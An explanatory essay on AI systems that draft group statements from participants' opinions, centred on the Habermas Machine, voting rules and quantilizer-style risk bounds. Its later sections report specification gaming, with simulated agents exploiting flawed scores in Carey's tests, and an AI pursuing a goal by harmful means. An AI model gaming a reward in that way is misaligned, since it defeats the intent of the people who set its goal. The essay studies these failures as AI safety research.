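# Group Statements Written by AI from People's Opinions: Selection or Generation?

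## Selecting a group statement and writing one

A group statement is a text that sets out a group's shared position on a question, such as the final report of a citizens' assembly or a residents' association's reply to a planning notice. For most of history, a member, a secretary or a committee has drafted these texts, but some AI systems now draft them too. These systems take opinions that group members have typed, write several versions of a common position, and pick one by a real or predicted vote. The best known is the Habermas Machine, which Google DeepMind presented in 2024.

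Simpler tools are already common in government. "Sense-making" software, for example, finds patterns in large numbers of comments and summarizes them. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Policy brief analyses 50 global AI citizen participation initiatives* (2026), which covers cases in 22 democratic countries, lists this software among the most widespread uses of AI in citizen participation. Beth Simone Noveck, who trains public servants to run consultations, warns in Reboot Democracy's *Democracy's Compression Problem* that such synthesis "is not neutral", because each act of compression determines what an institution sees and what disappears. A group statement makes a stronger claim than a summary because it is written in the group's own voice, while readers can take a summary as somebody's report about the group.

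### Five residents and three texts

In an invented example, five residents of a town each answer the question "Should we lower the voting age to 16?" in two sentences. This is one of the questions that Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) put to small groups in the UK, typically of five people, in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, the study that introduced the Habermas Machine.

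| Resident | Opinion |
|---|---|
| Ruth | Sixteen-year-olds who work pay tax, so they should have a say in how it is spent. Lower the age for every election. |
| Tomasz | At sixteen I would have voted the way my father told me to. Keep the age at 18. |
| Priya | Let them vote in council elections, where the issues are the buses and parks they use. Leave general elections as they are. |
| Alan | Most of them have never learned how a council works. Schools should teach how councils and parliament work, whatever happens to the voting age. |
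| Leila | I could live with a lower age for local elections. Let's see how many turn up before we go any further. |

Suppose the residents vote on one another's texts and Priya's wins. Her two sentences then become the group statement. Choosing among existing texts without changing their wording is called selection. Ruth and Tomasz may dislike the result, but it is clearly something a resident thought and wrote.

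Somebody could instead stitch a text together from the residents' own sentences:

> Working sixteen-year-olds pay tax, so they should have a say in how it is spent. They should be allowed to vote in council elections, where the issues are the buses and parks they use. Schools should teach how councils and parliament work, whether or not the voting age changes.

Every word comes from a resident, but Ruth still has reason to complain. She offered her sentence about tax as a reason for votes in every election, but in its new place it supports votes in council elections only. Tomasz's objection has been left out. Revel and Pénigaud (2025) recount in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* that the leading methods for summarizing text worked this way until the early 2020s. These "extractive" methods strung together the sentences that a statistical measure identified as important.

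Or the town could get a text that is new throughout:

> We support votes for 16- and 17-year-olds in council elections, provided they have completed a school course on how local government works. The age for general elections should stay at 18 until we know how many of them vote.

This is generation, which means writing a new text, even when it draws on people's opinions. Much of it comes from the participants: the council elections from Priya and Leila, the wait for turnout figures from Leila, and the lessons from Alan. But nobody proposed making the lessons a qualification for voting, and Alan wanted them "whatever happens to the voting age". The new text may also be the version that most of the five would like best, since it gives Tomasz some reassurance and Priya nearly everything she asked for.

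### Language models and reward models

A language model could have written that last text. A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of writing to estimate which word or piece of a word is likely to come next. It writes by choosing one, adding it to the text and estimating again. The choice usually involves some chance, so the same model can write a different draft from the same five opinions on every run, and a system can produce as many drafts as its designers want. Developers adapt a model to a particular job by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. For this job, the examples might be sets of opinions, each paired with a group statement that people rated highly.

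Revel and Pénigaud describe a reward model as a language model that developers have adapted to take in a pair of texts and return a single number instead of writing. If the pair is Ruth's two sentences and a draft, the number estimates how much Ruth would like the draft. Ranking ten drafts by score gives Ruth's predicted ballot. Repeating this for the other four residents produces a full set of ballots, although nobody has voted. A simulated election is a count of these predicted ballots.

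### The steps from opinions to a statement

Every process that turns five opinions into one statement requires much the same tasks, and either a person or a model can do most of them.

The five residents wrote their own opinions, but an AI agent can also write them. *Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website of the same name where an AI agent interviews its user, keeps notes, and can later write an opinion in the user's name for a discussion the user does not know about. The researchers measured how alike the opinions within a discussion were, on a scale where identical texts score 1. Opinions that agents wrote from their notes averaged 0.745, while opinions that followed an interview on the topic averaged 0.649. In one discussion, 36 of 54 agent-written opinions opened with the same phrase. The size of the gap is uncertain, because only 33 opinions followed an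 interview and people who complete one may already hold more distinctive views. Still, if agents had written the five residents' opinions, they might have left out Alan's "whatever happens to the voting age".

The next step is to gather candidates, the possible group statements from which the final one will come. The residents' own texts can serve as candidates, as participants' comments do on Polis, an online platform where people vote on each other's comments. A volunteer could also draft a few, or a model could produce thirty in a minute. The candidates limit every later step. If all of them contain the course condition, voting cannot remove it.

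The next step is to get each resident's preferences over the candidates. The residents can read and rank them, or a reward model can predict the rankings. Few people will read five hundred drafts, so prediction becomes more attractive as the pool grows. But even a perfect prediction of Ruth's ballot is information about her, not a vote she cast.

An aggregation rule, such as a voting method, turns individual preferences into one group choice. Anyone can check the arithmetic. The discretion lies with whoever picks the rule, because two defensible rules can produce different winners from the same ballots. Suppose three residents rank the new text first, Priya's second and the stitched one last, while the other two rank Priya's first, the stitched one second and the new text last. If only first choices count, the new text wins by three to two. The Borda count gives two points for a first place,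 one for a second and none for a third, so Priya's text wins by seven points to six. Revel and Pénigaud work through a similar case with seven voters.

Finally, someone may approve the result. The five could vote yes or no on the winning text, a council officer could sign it on their behalf, or a website could publish it and treat silence as assent. But silence is ambiguous. Habermolt lets users correct whatever their agents have written, and of the 91 users who had submitted an opinion through an agent hosted on the site, 8 had ever revised one. The other 83 may have been satisfied, or may never have looked. Explicit approval has limits too. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) finds that several critiques of AI mediation agree that endorsement is not enough, and that participants must also be able to trace, contest and reshape the way a text represents them.

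### Four combinations of writer and chooser

Of these jobs, writing the candidates and choosing among them matter most in deciding whose text it is. A person or a model can do either, which gives four combinations.

| | People choose | A model chooses |
|---|---|---|
| **People write** | The residents vote on their five texts, and Priya's wins. | A reward model predicts how each resident would rank the five texts, and the predicted winner becomes the statement. |
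| **A model writes** | A model drafts ten statements, and the residents rank them. | A model drafts ten statements, a reward model predicts the rankings, and the residents see only the winner. |

Real systems can fall into more than one cell. The Habermas Machine, for example, narrows down its own drafts with a simulated election and then has the participants rank the remaining drafts.

Low and colleagues also treat authorship and choice as separate design decisions, and they compared ten methods that differ in one or both. All ten belong in the bottom right cell, because the agents that stand in for Habermolt's users are models, but the results varied widely. The baseline was a statement that a single model wrote in one go from all the opinions. Two other models judged, for each agent, which statement better represented the agent's position. Habermolt's own method, in which any user's agent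 may add a candidate and every agent ranks the pool, beat the baseline in 62 per cent of clear verdicts according to one judge and 93 per cent according to the other. When one central model wrote fifteen candidates and the agents only ranked them, the figures fell to 24 and 36 per cent. Low and colleagues had expected that letting agents write the candidates would be a disadvantage, because an agent that writes to win might distort what its user believes.

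This comparison provides only limited evidence. It covered ten discussions, no users served as judges, and Habermolt's candidates had accumulated over weeks, while most of the rival methods worked in a single round. The judges also sometimes disagreed sharply. A statement drafted in one attempt, with an instruction to be specific, won 26 per cent of verdicts from one judge and 87 per cent from the other. Still, the comparison suggests that a sound selection method cannot be relied on to make up for a poor set of candidates.

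### Legitimacy and conservatism

Legitimacy is the standing that gives people reason to accept a statement as speaking for them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010), which is mostly about states and their laws, distinguishes a descriptive sense of the word, about what people believe, from a normative sense, about what is justified. The two can differ in the town. If the council tells the five that they chose the new text in a vote when no vote took place, all of them may believe that the text speaks for them, but they will have been deceived.

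Experiments mostly measure legitimacy in the descriptive sense. *AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) studies "losers' consent", which is whether people who did not get the outcome they wanted still accept it as fair. In the town, this would mean asking Tomasz about Priya's winning text. All 181 participants in the experiment faced decisions that went against their stated preferences on subjects such as the minimum wage. Those who could explore a display of other participants' experiences, with recordings of their voices, rated the process as more legitimate. So acceptance does not depend only on getting one's way. A survey cannot settle whether the process deserved the higher rating, because that is a normative question.

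The legitimacy of a group statement depends on who can be said to speak through it, and that need not be whoever wrote it. In *Forms of Talk*, the sociologist Goffman (1981) divided the idea of a speaker into several roles. The author selects the sentiments and the words. The principal is the party whose position the words establish and who is committed to them, often in the name of a "we". *Participation* (2004) illustrates these roles with a head of state's speech, in which the speechwriter is the author and the head of state is the principal. By that reasoning, a text that no resident wrote could still be the residents' own. But a head of state can strike out a line before anyone hears it, and a process that ends with a simulated election gives the five residents no such opportunity.

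*Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) reports that some participants who had an AI speak for them feared losing authorship of their contributions when it elaborated on them or reframed what they meant. Others felt that the AI's mediation gave them back some autonomy in a discussion that higher-ranking members would otherwise have dominated.

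A process is conservative, in a sense unrelated to party politics, if its output stays close to what people would themselves have proposed. AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend, has a similar term. An entry titled *conservative concept* on the Alignment Forum, a website for such research, gives the example of an AI whose task is to produce smiles. The AI might make tiny molecular smiley faces. A conservative system would count only the familiar kind of smile, on a human being who feels pleasure, and would produce it only by familiar means. One of the familiar means in the entry is heroin, so staying close to precedent limits surprises but does not rule out bad ideas.

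The same holds in the town, where selecting from the residents' own texts can only return something that at least one person proposed. The result may not be typical: if a sixth neighbour had called for taking the vote away from everyone over 70, selection could have returned that. Generation can produce something nobody proposed, though it may well stay close to what people wrote. For example, a new sentence that puts Priya's position in plainer words hardly departs from it. The course condition departs further, but it is hard to say how much further, because the standard is what people would have proposed, and nobody asked Alan whether he would have proposed it.

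A text can have either property without the other. If a council officer agrees with Tomasz and publishes his two sentences as the residents' view, the statement is as conservative as possible, but the other four residents had no part in it. If the five instead read the new text, argue over the course condition and adopt the text unanimously, it has a strong claim to represent them. But it also contains a rule that perhaps none of them would have come up with, and if that rule shuts out pupils whose school does not offer the course, the residents' unanimous approval does not change that.

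When residents write the candidate statements and choose among them, the process tends to be both legitimate and conservative, and it is hard to tell how much of either property comes from the vote. A system that writes its own candidates and then holds a real or simulated election over them keeps the vote but replaces the writers. It is unclear how much of the legitimacy and conservatism remains.

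## How the Habermas Machine writes and chooses statements

In a Habermas Machine session, a language model writes all the candidate statements, while participants write opinions and criticism and rank the statements. Tessler and colleagues designed the system as a "caucus mediator", a go-between who meets each party in private and then proposes something everyone might accept. They named it after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who held that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would come to agree.

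A round deals with one question and takes about 15 minutes.

| Step | Who does it | Kind of step |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Write opinions | Each participant, in private | Input |
| 2. Write 16 drafts | Language model | Generation |
| 3. Choose one of the 16 | Reward model predicts the ballots, a voting rule counts them | Selection, predicted votes |
| 4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are four winners | Both models | Generation, then selection by predicted votes |
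| 5. Rank the four | Participants | Selection, real votes |
| 6. Criticize the winner | Each participant, in private | Input |
| 7. Write and narrow down revised statements | Both models | Generation, then selection by predicted votes |
| 8. Rank the revised statements | Participants | Selection, real votes |
| 9. Choose between the first winner and the revised winner | Participants | Selection, real votes |

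The participants therefore hold two ranked elections and make one last two-way choice. Every other vote is a prediction.

### Opinions and drafts

Each participant has five minutes to write a paragraph of 10 to 200 words. In the study, the paragraphs averaged 65 words, and most gave both a position and a reason for it. Participants don't see one another's paragraphs, so they learn about the others' views only through the group statements. If Ruth, in the invented town, reads a draft that requires a school course for voting, she can't tell whether Alan asked for that requirement or the model added it.

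The drafts come from a fine-tuned version of Chinchilla, a 2022 language model with 70 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. The model receives the question and all the opinions together. Tessler and colleagues fine-tuned it on statements that earlier participants had rated highly for quality, using data from 2,473 people in 578 groups.

The model wrote those examples itself. According to *habermas machine*, an explainer on the forum LessWrong that draws on the study's supplementary materials, the fine-tuning had three cycles. In each cycle, the model wrote statements, new participants rated them, and those that averaged above 5 on a 7-point scale went into the training set. Participants therefore shaped how the model learned to write group statements by rating its attempts, without writing any examples themselves.

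In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (2025), Tessler, Evans and colleagues acknowledge that the 2024 system had no special mechanism for producing a varied or representative set of drafts, and only stopped the model from proposing exactly the same draft twice.

### Predicted ballots

The reward model is a second, much smaller version of Chinchilla, with 1.4 billion parameters. Its inputs are the question, a person's opinion, a draft and, after the critique stage, that person's critique. Tessler and colleagues call it "personalized", but its only information about the person is what that person typed in that round.

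They trained it on real rankings. A participant who ranks four statements has in effect made six choices between pairs, and training adjusts the model until its scores fit such choices. The link between scores and choices is a standard formula, the Bradley-Terry model:

> probability of preferring draft A to draft B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

The probability is 50 per cent when the scores are equal, 73 per cent when the gap is one point, and 88 per cent when it is two points. The designers also trained the model to predict whether participants had rated a statement's quality as high, so it learned something about which texts people find well written.

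The simulated election uses only the order of each person's predicted scores. If the model predicts that Ruth slightly prefers one draft and that Tomasz detests it, his stronger feeling gives his ballot no extra weight.

Tessler and colleagues report 16 drafts for each simulated election in the 2024 study. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) gives the same number and adds that participants ranked four statements. The LessWrong explainer gives both figures. The designers' 2025 essay mentions 32 drafts as an example of how many such a system might write.

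A more important difference is that *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) describes the four statements as the top four of one election, whereas in the 2024 study the system repeated the whole procedure for each statement it showed. The four statements were therefore chosen from 64 drafts, and predicted votes eliminated the other 60 before participants read any of them.

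### A Schulze election by hand

Both the simulated and the real elections use the Schulze method, a voting rule devised by Markus Schulze. Three drafts are enough to show how it works. Suppose that the model has written these for the five residents:

- **Course:** 16- and 17-year-olds may vote in council elections if they have completed a school course on local government.
- **Trial:** 16- and 17-year-olds may vote in the next council election, and schools should prepare them for it.
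- **Eighteen:** The voting age stays at 18 for every election.

| Resident | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | Trial | Course | Eighteen |
| Priya | Trial | Course | Eighteen |
| Leila | Course | Trial | Eighteen |
| Alan | Course | Trial | Eighteen |
| Tomasz | Eighteen | Course | Trial |

The method compares the drafts two at a time. Leila, Alan and Tomasz rank Course above Trial, so Course beats Trial by three to two. Course and Trial each beat Eighteen by four to one. Under the Schulze method, a draft that beats each of the others head to head always wins, so Course becomes the group statement. It wins partly because Tomasz, who wants no change at all, finds it less bad than Trial.

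Head-to-head results can also form a cycle. Suppose Ruth and Priya swap their second and third choices because they would rather leave the age at 18 than accept the course condition. Eighteen now beats Course three to two, Course still beats Trial three to two, and Trial still beats Eighteen four to one.

In that case the method also counts indirect wins. It follows chains of victories from one draft to another, and a chain's strength is the smallest number of winning votes in any of its links. Trial beats Eighteen directly with a strength of 4. The only chain from Eighteen back to Trial goes through Course and has two links of 3, so its strength is 3 and Trial finishes ahead of Eighteen. Course beats Trial directly with a strength of 3. The chain from Trial to Course goes through Eighteen, with links of 4 and 3, so its strength is also 3 and the two drafts tie. Course and Eighteen also tie,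 at 3 each.

No draft finishes ahead of Course or Trial, so they tie, and the organizers need another rule to separate them. *The Schulze Method of Voting* (Schulze, 2018) has a chapter on breaking ties. With five voters and three drafts, every circle ends in a tie of some kind if nobody ranks two drafts as equal. With 16 drafts there are longer chains, and a circle can have a single winner.

The LessWrong explainer lists resistance to strategic voting as one of two reasons for choosing this method. Strategic voting can still work, however. In the example, if Ruth and Priya had pretended to prefer Eighteen to Course, they would have turned a defeat for Trial into a tie. In a simulated election they don't cast ballots, but they could exaggerate their opinions, from which the model predicts their ballots. The designers' 2025 essay treats such misrepresentation as an open problem.

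### Near-identical drafts

The other reason is a property called independence of clones. Clones are candidates that every voter ranks next to one another. A voting rule is independent of clones if adding or removing clones of a candidate doesn't change whether that candidate or one of its clones wins.

Many familiar rules lack this property. In the first set of ballots, Course and Trial tie with two votes each if only first choices count. If the model had written Course twice, once beginning "We support" and once "We are in favour of", Leila might choose one version and Alan the other. Trial would then win with two votes, against one for each version of Course.

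The Borda count has the opposite fault, since adding a copy of a draft can help that draft win. On the original ballots, Course beats Trial by seven points to six. If a copy of Trial is added and everyone ranks it just below the first version, first place among the four drafts is worth three points, and Trial wins by eleven to ten. Under the Schulze method, a version of Course wins both times, because the number of copies does not affect how many residents prefer Course to Trial.

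The problem matters much more with machine drafts than with human candidates. A model that writes 16 drafts from the same five opinions is likely to repeat itself, and a check for exact duplicates misses drafts that differ only by a comma. Without independence of clones, the result could depend on how many times the model wrote each position. As Chooi and colleagues object, however, this protection covers only drafts that every voter ranks next to each other. It also doesn't help a position that appears in none of the 16 drafts.

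### Real votes and critiques

The participants then read the four remaining statements, rate how much they agree with each and how good its argument is, and rank all four. The Schulze method picks a winner from the participants' own rankings, and each participant writes a private critique of it.

To write the next set of drafts, the model receives the original opinions, the winning statement and the critiques. Alan might write, "Teach it in schools, but don't make it a condition for voting." The model could drop the condition, soften it, or rewrite a sentence that Priya liked. Alan cannot remove the condition himself. He has more influence than in a plain vote, because he can explain what is wrong, but less than a committee member who can edit the text.

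In practice, the redrafting may change little. The explainer describes a session on compulsory voting, taken from the supplementary materials, in which all the revised statements differed from the first winner only in minor details. That first winner advised the government to raise turnout without compulsion, an idea that none of the participants had brought up. The participants ranked this statement above three others, which came from simplified versions of the system that lacked the fine-tuning, the simulated election or both.

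So the group chose, by a real vote, a statement proposing something that no participant had proposed. One session does not show how often this happens, and the vote cannot show whether the participants knew that the idea was new. They knew that an algorithm had written the statements, but each could reasonably have assumed that the idea came from someone else in the group.

### The 2022 predecessor

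Most of this method existed two years earlier. In *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (2022), Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues also asked small groups in the UK for written opinions, had Chinchilla write 16 drafts and used a reward model to predict how much each person would agree with each draft. But the participants only rated the resulting statements and did not elect one, and there was no critique stage.

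The earlier system also had no ballots. It combined the predicted scores with a social welfare function, a formula from economics that turns the well-being of individuals into one figure for the group:

> W = [(u₁^(1−α) + … + uₙ^(1−α)) / n]^(1/(1−α))

The terms u₁ to uₙ are the predicted scores of the n participants, and α sets how much inequality between the scores counts against a draft. When α is 0, W is the ordinary average, which is the utilitarian standard. As α grows without limit, W approaches the lowest score in the group, a standard that Bakker and colleagues link to the philosopher John Rawls. The formula is undefined when α is 1, so W is instead the nth root of the product of all the scores.

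Suppose one draft scores 7 with four residents and 1 with Tomasz, while another scores 5 with all five. The first has the higher average, 5.8 against 5. The second has the higher minimum, 5 against 1, and the higher product, which gives a geometric mean of 5 against about 4.7. The choice of α therefore determines whether the draft that four residents prefer can win despite Tomasz's low score.

However, when Bakker and colleagues compared the welfare functions in experiments, the choice of function did not reliably change the average agreement or the agreement of the most dissatisfied member. They suggest that the statements chosen by average score already took account of minority views. The 16 drafts may also have often been too alike for the choice of function to matter much, in which case the outcome depended more on the writing than on the rule for choosing.

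When participants rated the machine's statements alongside the opinions of the others in their group, they preferred their favourite machine statement to their favourite opinion 65 per cent of the time. This comparison gives the machine some advantage, because the people who wrote the opinions were speaking for themselves, not trying to please the group.

The researchers also tested whether the statements depended on the group's opinions. For some statements, they silently left out one or two members' opinions. The excluded members agreed with the result about half a point less on a 7-point scale than the included members did, but rated its quality similarly. The model was therefore using what people wrote, although the difference was modest even though the excluded members' opinions were left out entirely.

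The researchers published an example picked at random from those with three opinions on a divisive question, in this case whether to lower speed limits. One participant wanted lower and better-enforced limits in built-up areas but no change to the higher ones. Another wanted lower limits because fast driving pollutes and wastes fuel. The third thought the limits mainly fine. The machine's statement begins "We believe that speed limits are currently appropriate", followed by requests for stricter enforcement near schools and more education about the effects of fast driving, including pollution. None of the participants had mentioned education. The second participant had given pollution as a reason to lower the limits, but the statement rejects lower limits and includes pollution only as something to teach drivers about.

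The 2024 system replaced welfare functions with rankings. The designers explained in a 2025 essay that adding up scores relies on the doubtful assumption that one person's strength of feeling can be compared with another's, and that it may reward people who exaggerate how much they like or dislike an option.

### What the designers want the statements for

Bakker and colleagues warned that somebody might present a machine-written consensus as unanimous, or use it to justify actions it does not warrant. The designers' later accounts therefore give the statements a limited role. In the 2025 essay, Tessler and colleagues write that they do not intend the system to produce binding policies on its own. Its texts are proposals that should prompt further discussion, and people may criticize, refine and finally approve or reject them. A human facilitator could also edit the system's first drafts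 before the group sees them. The 2024 study adds that the system cannot check facts, and that any real use should be part of a larger deliberative process with a balanced choice of participants.

The designers also use "common ground" in a weak sense taken from linguistics, meaning whatever people accept for the purposes of a conversation, whether or not they believe it. In this sense, Tomasz could endorse a statement as a fair account of where the discussion stands and still disagree with it. But the statements are typically written in the first person plural ("We believe"), and a reader who doesn't know the linguistic definition will take them as reports of what the group believes.

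The procedure is also less demanding than its stated purpose. In the last step, participants choose which of two statements they prefer and cannot reject both. Someone who dislikes every statement can give low agreement ratings, but only the rankings determine the winners, so rejection has to come later, from some other body or procedure. This matters most where the agreed text binds people, as in contracts, jury deliberation and constitutional conventions, which are among the uses Tessler and colleagues suggested in 2024.

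### Later versions

Chinchilla is now several generations old, and the 2025 essay points out that a similar system could run on ordinary chatbots with suitable instructions. But when the designers tested Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger Google model from 2024, on predicting participants' rankings without fine-tuning, it did worse than the small reward model. They expected a larger model with the same fine-tuning as the reward model to outperform both. The comparison is weak evidence about the models of 2026, but it suggests that data on real people's preferences mattered more than model size for this task.

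Bakker also co-wrote Low and colleagues' study of Habermolt, the 2026 platform on which AI agents represent their users. Habermolt keeps the Schulze method but has no rounds. When an agent adds a candidate, the platform places it in the middle of every other agent's ranking, where it stays until that agent moves it, and recalculates the winner. Users edit what their agents have written, including candidates, instead of writing critiques. They can therefore put their own words into a text that may win, which participants in the Habermas Machine cannot do.

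*Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) includes a small imitation of the Habermas Machine that runs on Llama 3.1 8B, a freely available model from Meta. It writes four candidate statements and goes through one round of critique. Participants supply only their initial opinions, and the model uses those to write the critiques.

The same study tests a method that selects among statements while the model is still writing them. The program scores each continuation by how well it fits the participant it suits least, and keeps the four best unfinished statements. It measures fit by perplexity, a model's estimate of how improbable a text is, calculated separately for each participant. Participants could not sensibly rank these half-finished sentences.

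## What choosing among machine-written drafts guarantees about risk

An AI system that searches for whatever scores highest on its goal can settle on something nobody intended. *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives the example of a system meant to cure cancer, which could lower cancer rates by raising the rate of another fatal illness. One safety proposal is to let such a system choose only among options that people would plausibly suggest. People rarely suggest that kind of cure, so the system would rarely choose it, however well it scored.

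A vote over 64 drafts limits risk only relative to whoever wrote the drafts, which in the Habermas Machine was a model. That limit is easy to calculate. The vote looks like an application of conservatism, which is attractive in AI safety, because it can only choose a draft already on the list.

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI, gave the proposal a mathematical form in a 2016 workshop paper. Her quantilizer starts from a base distribution, which gives the probability of each possible action, for example how likely a person would be to take it. The designers also supply a score for how well each action serves the goal. The quantilizer discards all but the best-scoring fraction q of the base distribution and picks at random from what is left. If q is 0.1, it picks from the top tenth. If q is 1, it discards nothing and imitates people. As q approaches 0, its behavior approaches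 that of a system that always takes the top-scoring action people might take.

Let D(a) be the probability of action a in the base distribution, and Q(a) the probability that the quantilizer picks it. The surviving actions have a total base probability of q, so dividing each by q makes them add up to 1:

> Q(a) = D(a)/q if a survives, and 0 if it does not

An action on the cut-off line keeps only part of its probability. For every action, Q(a) is at most D(a)/q. Let c(a) be the nonnegative harm that action a does, which the designers do not need to know.

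> expected harm of the quantilizer = Σ Q(a) × c(a) ≤ Σ [D(a)/q] × c(a) = (1/q) × expected harm of the base

Suppose a town collects 100 proposals for spending a grant. Ninety-nine are harmless, and one would do £1 million of damage that the scoring formula doesn't count. If the town picks one at random, with each equally likely, the expected damage is £10,000. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 picks at random from the ten best-scoring proposals, so if the bad one is among them, the expected damage is ten times as high, at £100,000. If the bad one scores highest, a system that always takes the top scorer is certain to do £1 million of damage.

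The proof does not use the score, so the bound holds even if the score is badly wrong. *When to use quantilization*, a post on the forum LessWrong, explains why the designers cannot get a better guarantee from a cleverer mixture of imitating and optimizing. It argues that any strategy that gives one action a much larger share than the base did will have much higher expected harm than the base if all the hidden harm lies in that action.

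The practical gains are less clear. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with deliberately flawed scores: driving a car up a hill, making a figure hop, and playing pinball. Systems that maximized the score exploited its flaws every time. The hopping figure, for example, leaned forward and fell over because the score rewarded leaning. Quantilizers did better than these systems on all three tasks. But only the strictest quantilizer, which copied the top 1 per cent of attempts, did substantially better than plain imitation of the human players, and only at hopping. On the other two tasks, quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation.

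### The factor of 64

The Habermas Machine does not rank every text its model could write and keep the top fraction. It draws a number of drafts, N, and a vote picks one. A similar bound still applies. Call anything objectionable that a reader could find in a text a flaw, such as an insult or an invented fact, and let p be the chance that a single draft contains it. A flawed draft can win only if the model has written one, so:

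> chance that the winner is flawed ≤ chance that at least one of the N drafts is flawed ≤ N × p

This bound holds whether the winner is chosen by the Schulze method, the Borda count, or a malicious official who always picks the worst draft. It also applies to harm, since the winner's harm cannot exceed the total harm of all N drafts. Choosing among N drafts therefore has the same upper bound as a quantilizer with q = 1/N.

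In the first half of a Habermas Machine round, each simulated election chooses among 16 drafts. If each draft has a given flaw with probability p, the winner has it with probability at most 16p. Participants then choose among four such winners, so the statement they choose has the flaw with probability at most 64p. If p is 1 in 10,000, that limit is 0.64 per cent.

| Drafts with the flaw | Ceiling (64 × p) | Chance that at least one of 64 independent drafts has it |
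|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.64% | 0.64% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 6.4% | 6.2% |
| 1 in 100 | 64% | 47% |
| 1 in 20 | No limit | 96% |

The guarantee is therefore useful only when the flaw is rare. It also assumes the worst case for how people vote. If voters notice the flaw and dislike it, they will vote against drafts that contain it, and the actual risk will be much lower than the guaranteed maximum.

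Voting can make a rare fault common, though, if a majority likes it. Chooi and colleagues imagine a model that nearly always writes a neutral summary but 1 per cent of the time writes a summary that insults a minority. If a slight majority of the group enjoys the insult, the Schulze method will choose it whenever it appears among otherwise interchangeable drafts. With 64 drafts and accurate predictions of the ballots, the insult would win in 47 per cent of sessions.

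Neither Taylor's theorem nor the research on choosing among samples deals with group statements, so applying the bound to the Habermas Machine is an inference. It assumes that nobody edits the winning text, that every draft is counted, including those from sessions the organizers reran because they disliked the result, and that the ban on exact duplicates doesn't make later drafts much worse than the first. The last assumption seems safe because a model can word the same position in many ways.

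The assumption most likely to fail is that somebody knows p, the rate of flawed drafts. An organizer would need to check about 30,000 drafts without finding a flaw to be 95 per cent confident that p is below 1 in 10,000. Even then, p is an average, and the rate could be 1 in a million for a question about bus timetables and 1 in 20 for one about immigration. A participant who knew how the model behaved could also write an opinion that pushes the rate up.

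### Residents' texts and the model's drafts

When the five residents of the invented town choose among their own texts instead, there are only five candidates, so the ceiling on the chance that the winner has a given flaw is five times the chance that a resident would write it. If 1 resident in 10,000 would, the ceiling is 0.05 per cent.

Part of this advantage comes from having fewer candidates, and that part disappears in a large consultation. The ceiling is calculated the same way for human-written and machine-written texts. If 1,000 residents each submit a text, it is 10 per cent, compared with 0.64 per cent for 64 drafts from a model with the same flaw rate.

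More importantly, the two ceilings are multiples of different rates. One rate depends on what residents write, and the other on what the tuned model writes. Suppose no resident would propose charging 16-year-olds a fee to register as voters, but the model does so in 1 draft out of 200. Selection among residents' texts would never produce the fee, but selection among 64 drafts could produce it in up to 27 per cent of sessions, and nobody could predict this from how residents write. Carey sets out a general version of the problem, which Taylor had already proved. If a strategy gives any chance to an action that the human demonstrators never take, its hidden losses have no limit.

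In the session on compulsory voting, the Habermas Machine's model added the idea of raising turnout without compulsion. That idea is hardly alarming, and plenty of people in the UK would have thought of it. Five opinions are too few to show what residents in general would never write. To measure how often the model writes things that no resident would, researchers would need a large collection of group statements written by residents on the same questions.

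There is reason to expect a gap, because fine-tuning had already changed the model's outputs before the first session. Each of the three cycles, which trained the model on roughly 5,000 of its own well-rated statements, resembles a quantilizer that keeps the best-rated fraction. If a quarter of the statements passed the quality filter each time, and the model learned to reproduce exactly the mix that passed, a text could have become four times as likely in each cycle and 64 times as likely after three.

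The quarter is only an illustration, since *habermas machine* could not establish from the study what fraction passed. Training also does not exactly copy the mix of statements that passed. A model that learns from well-rated statements may pick up a general habit, such as adding a compromise at the end, and apply it in cases no rater saw. So there is no ceiling on the risk relative to the original model before fine-tuning, let alone relative to the people whose writing that model learned from.

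Chooi and colleagues suggest moving the base closer to the group by picking a voter at random and having the model write from that person's perspective. The result would still be a model's idea of what the voter would say.

### Redrafting

The factor of 64 applies only to the first half of a round. The redrafts come from a new base distribution, because the first winner and the critiques have changed the model's input.

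Suppose the second half also uses 64 drafts, and the flaw rate among drafts stays at 1 in 10,000 whichever statement won the first half. The participants end up with one of the two winners, so the upper limits for the two halves add up. At most 1.28 per cent of final statements will have the flaw, 128 times the rate among drafts.

But the flaw rate may well depend on which statement wins the first round. If that statement makes a school course a condition for voting, most of the revisions will probably contain the condition too. The fair comparison is then with a process without selection, in which the model writes one draft, participants criticize it, and the model writes one revision. Compared with that process, selection can make any given first statement up to 64 times as likely. Assuming that the same statement draws the same critiques, selection can then make any given revision of it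 up to 64 times as likely too. A flaw in the revised winner could therefore be up to 64 × 64, or 4,096, times as common as it would be without selection. A flaw that would otherwise appear in 1 revision in 10,000 could appear in up to 41 per cent of revised winners.

No real group is likely to come near that figure, because the votes in both halves would have to favour the flaw and the critiques would have to leave it uncorrected. The calculation shows only that the mathematics offers little protection after a second round, so any protection has to come from the participants. Repetition is a problem for quantilizers too, and MIRI lists repeated games among the situations in which Taylor found that they behave poorly.

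### How far selection moves an ordinary draft

We can infer little about how selection affects ordinary drafts from an upper limit on rare flaws. Researchers study this effect with best-of-N sampling, in which a system draws N texts, scores each with a reward model and outputs the highest-scoring one. According to *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch, 2024), best-of-N multiplies a text's probability by N × F^(N−1), where F is the fraction of the model's output that scores lower than that text.

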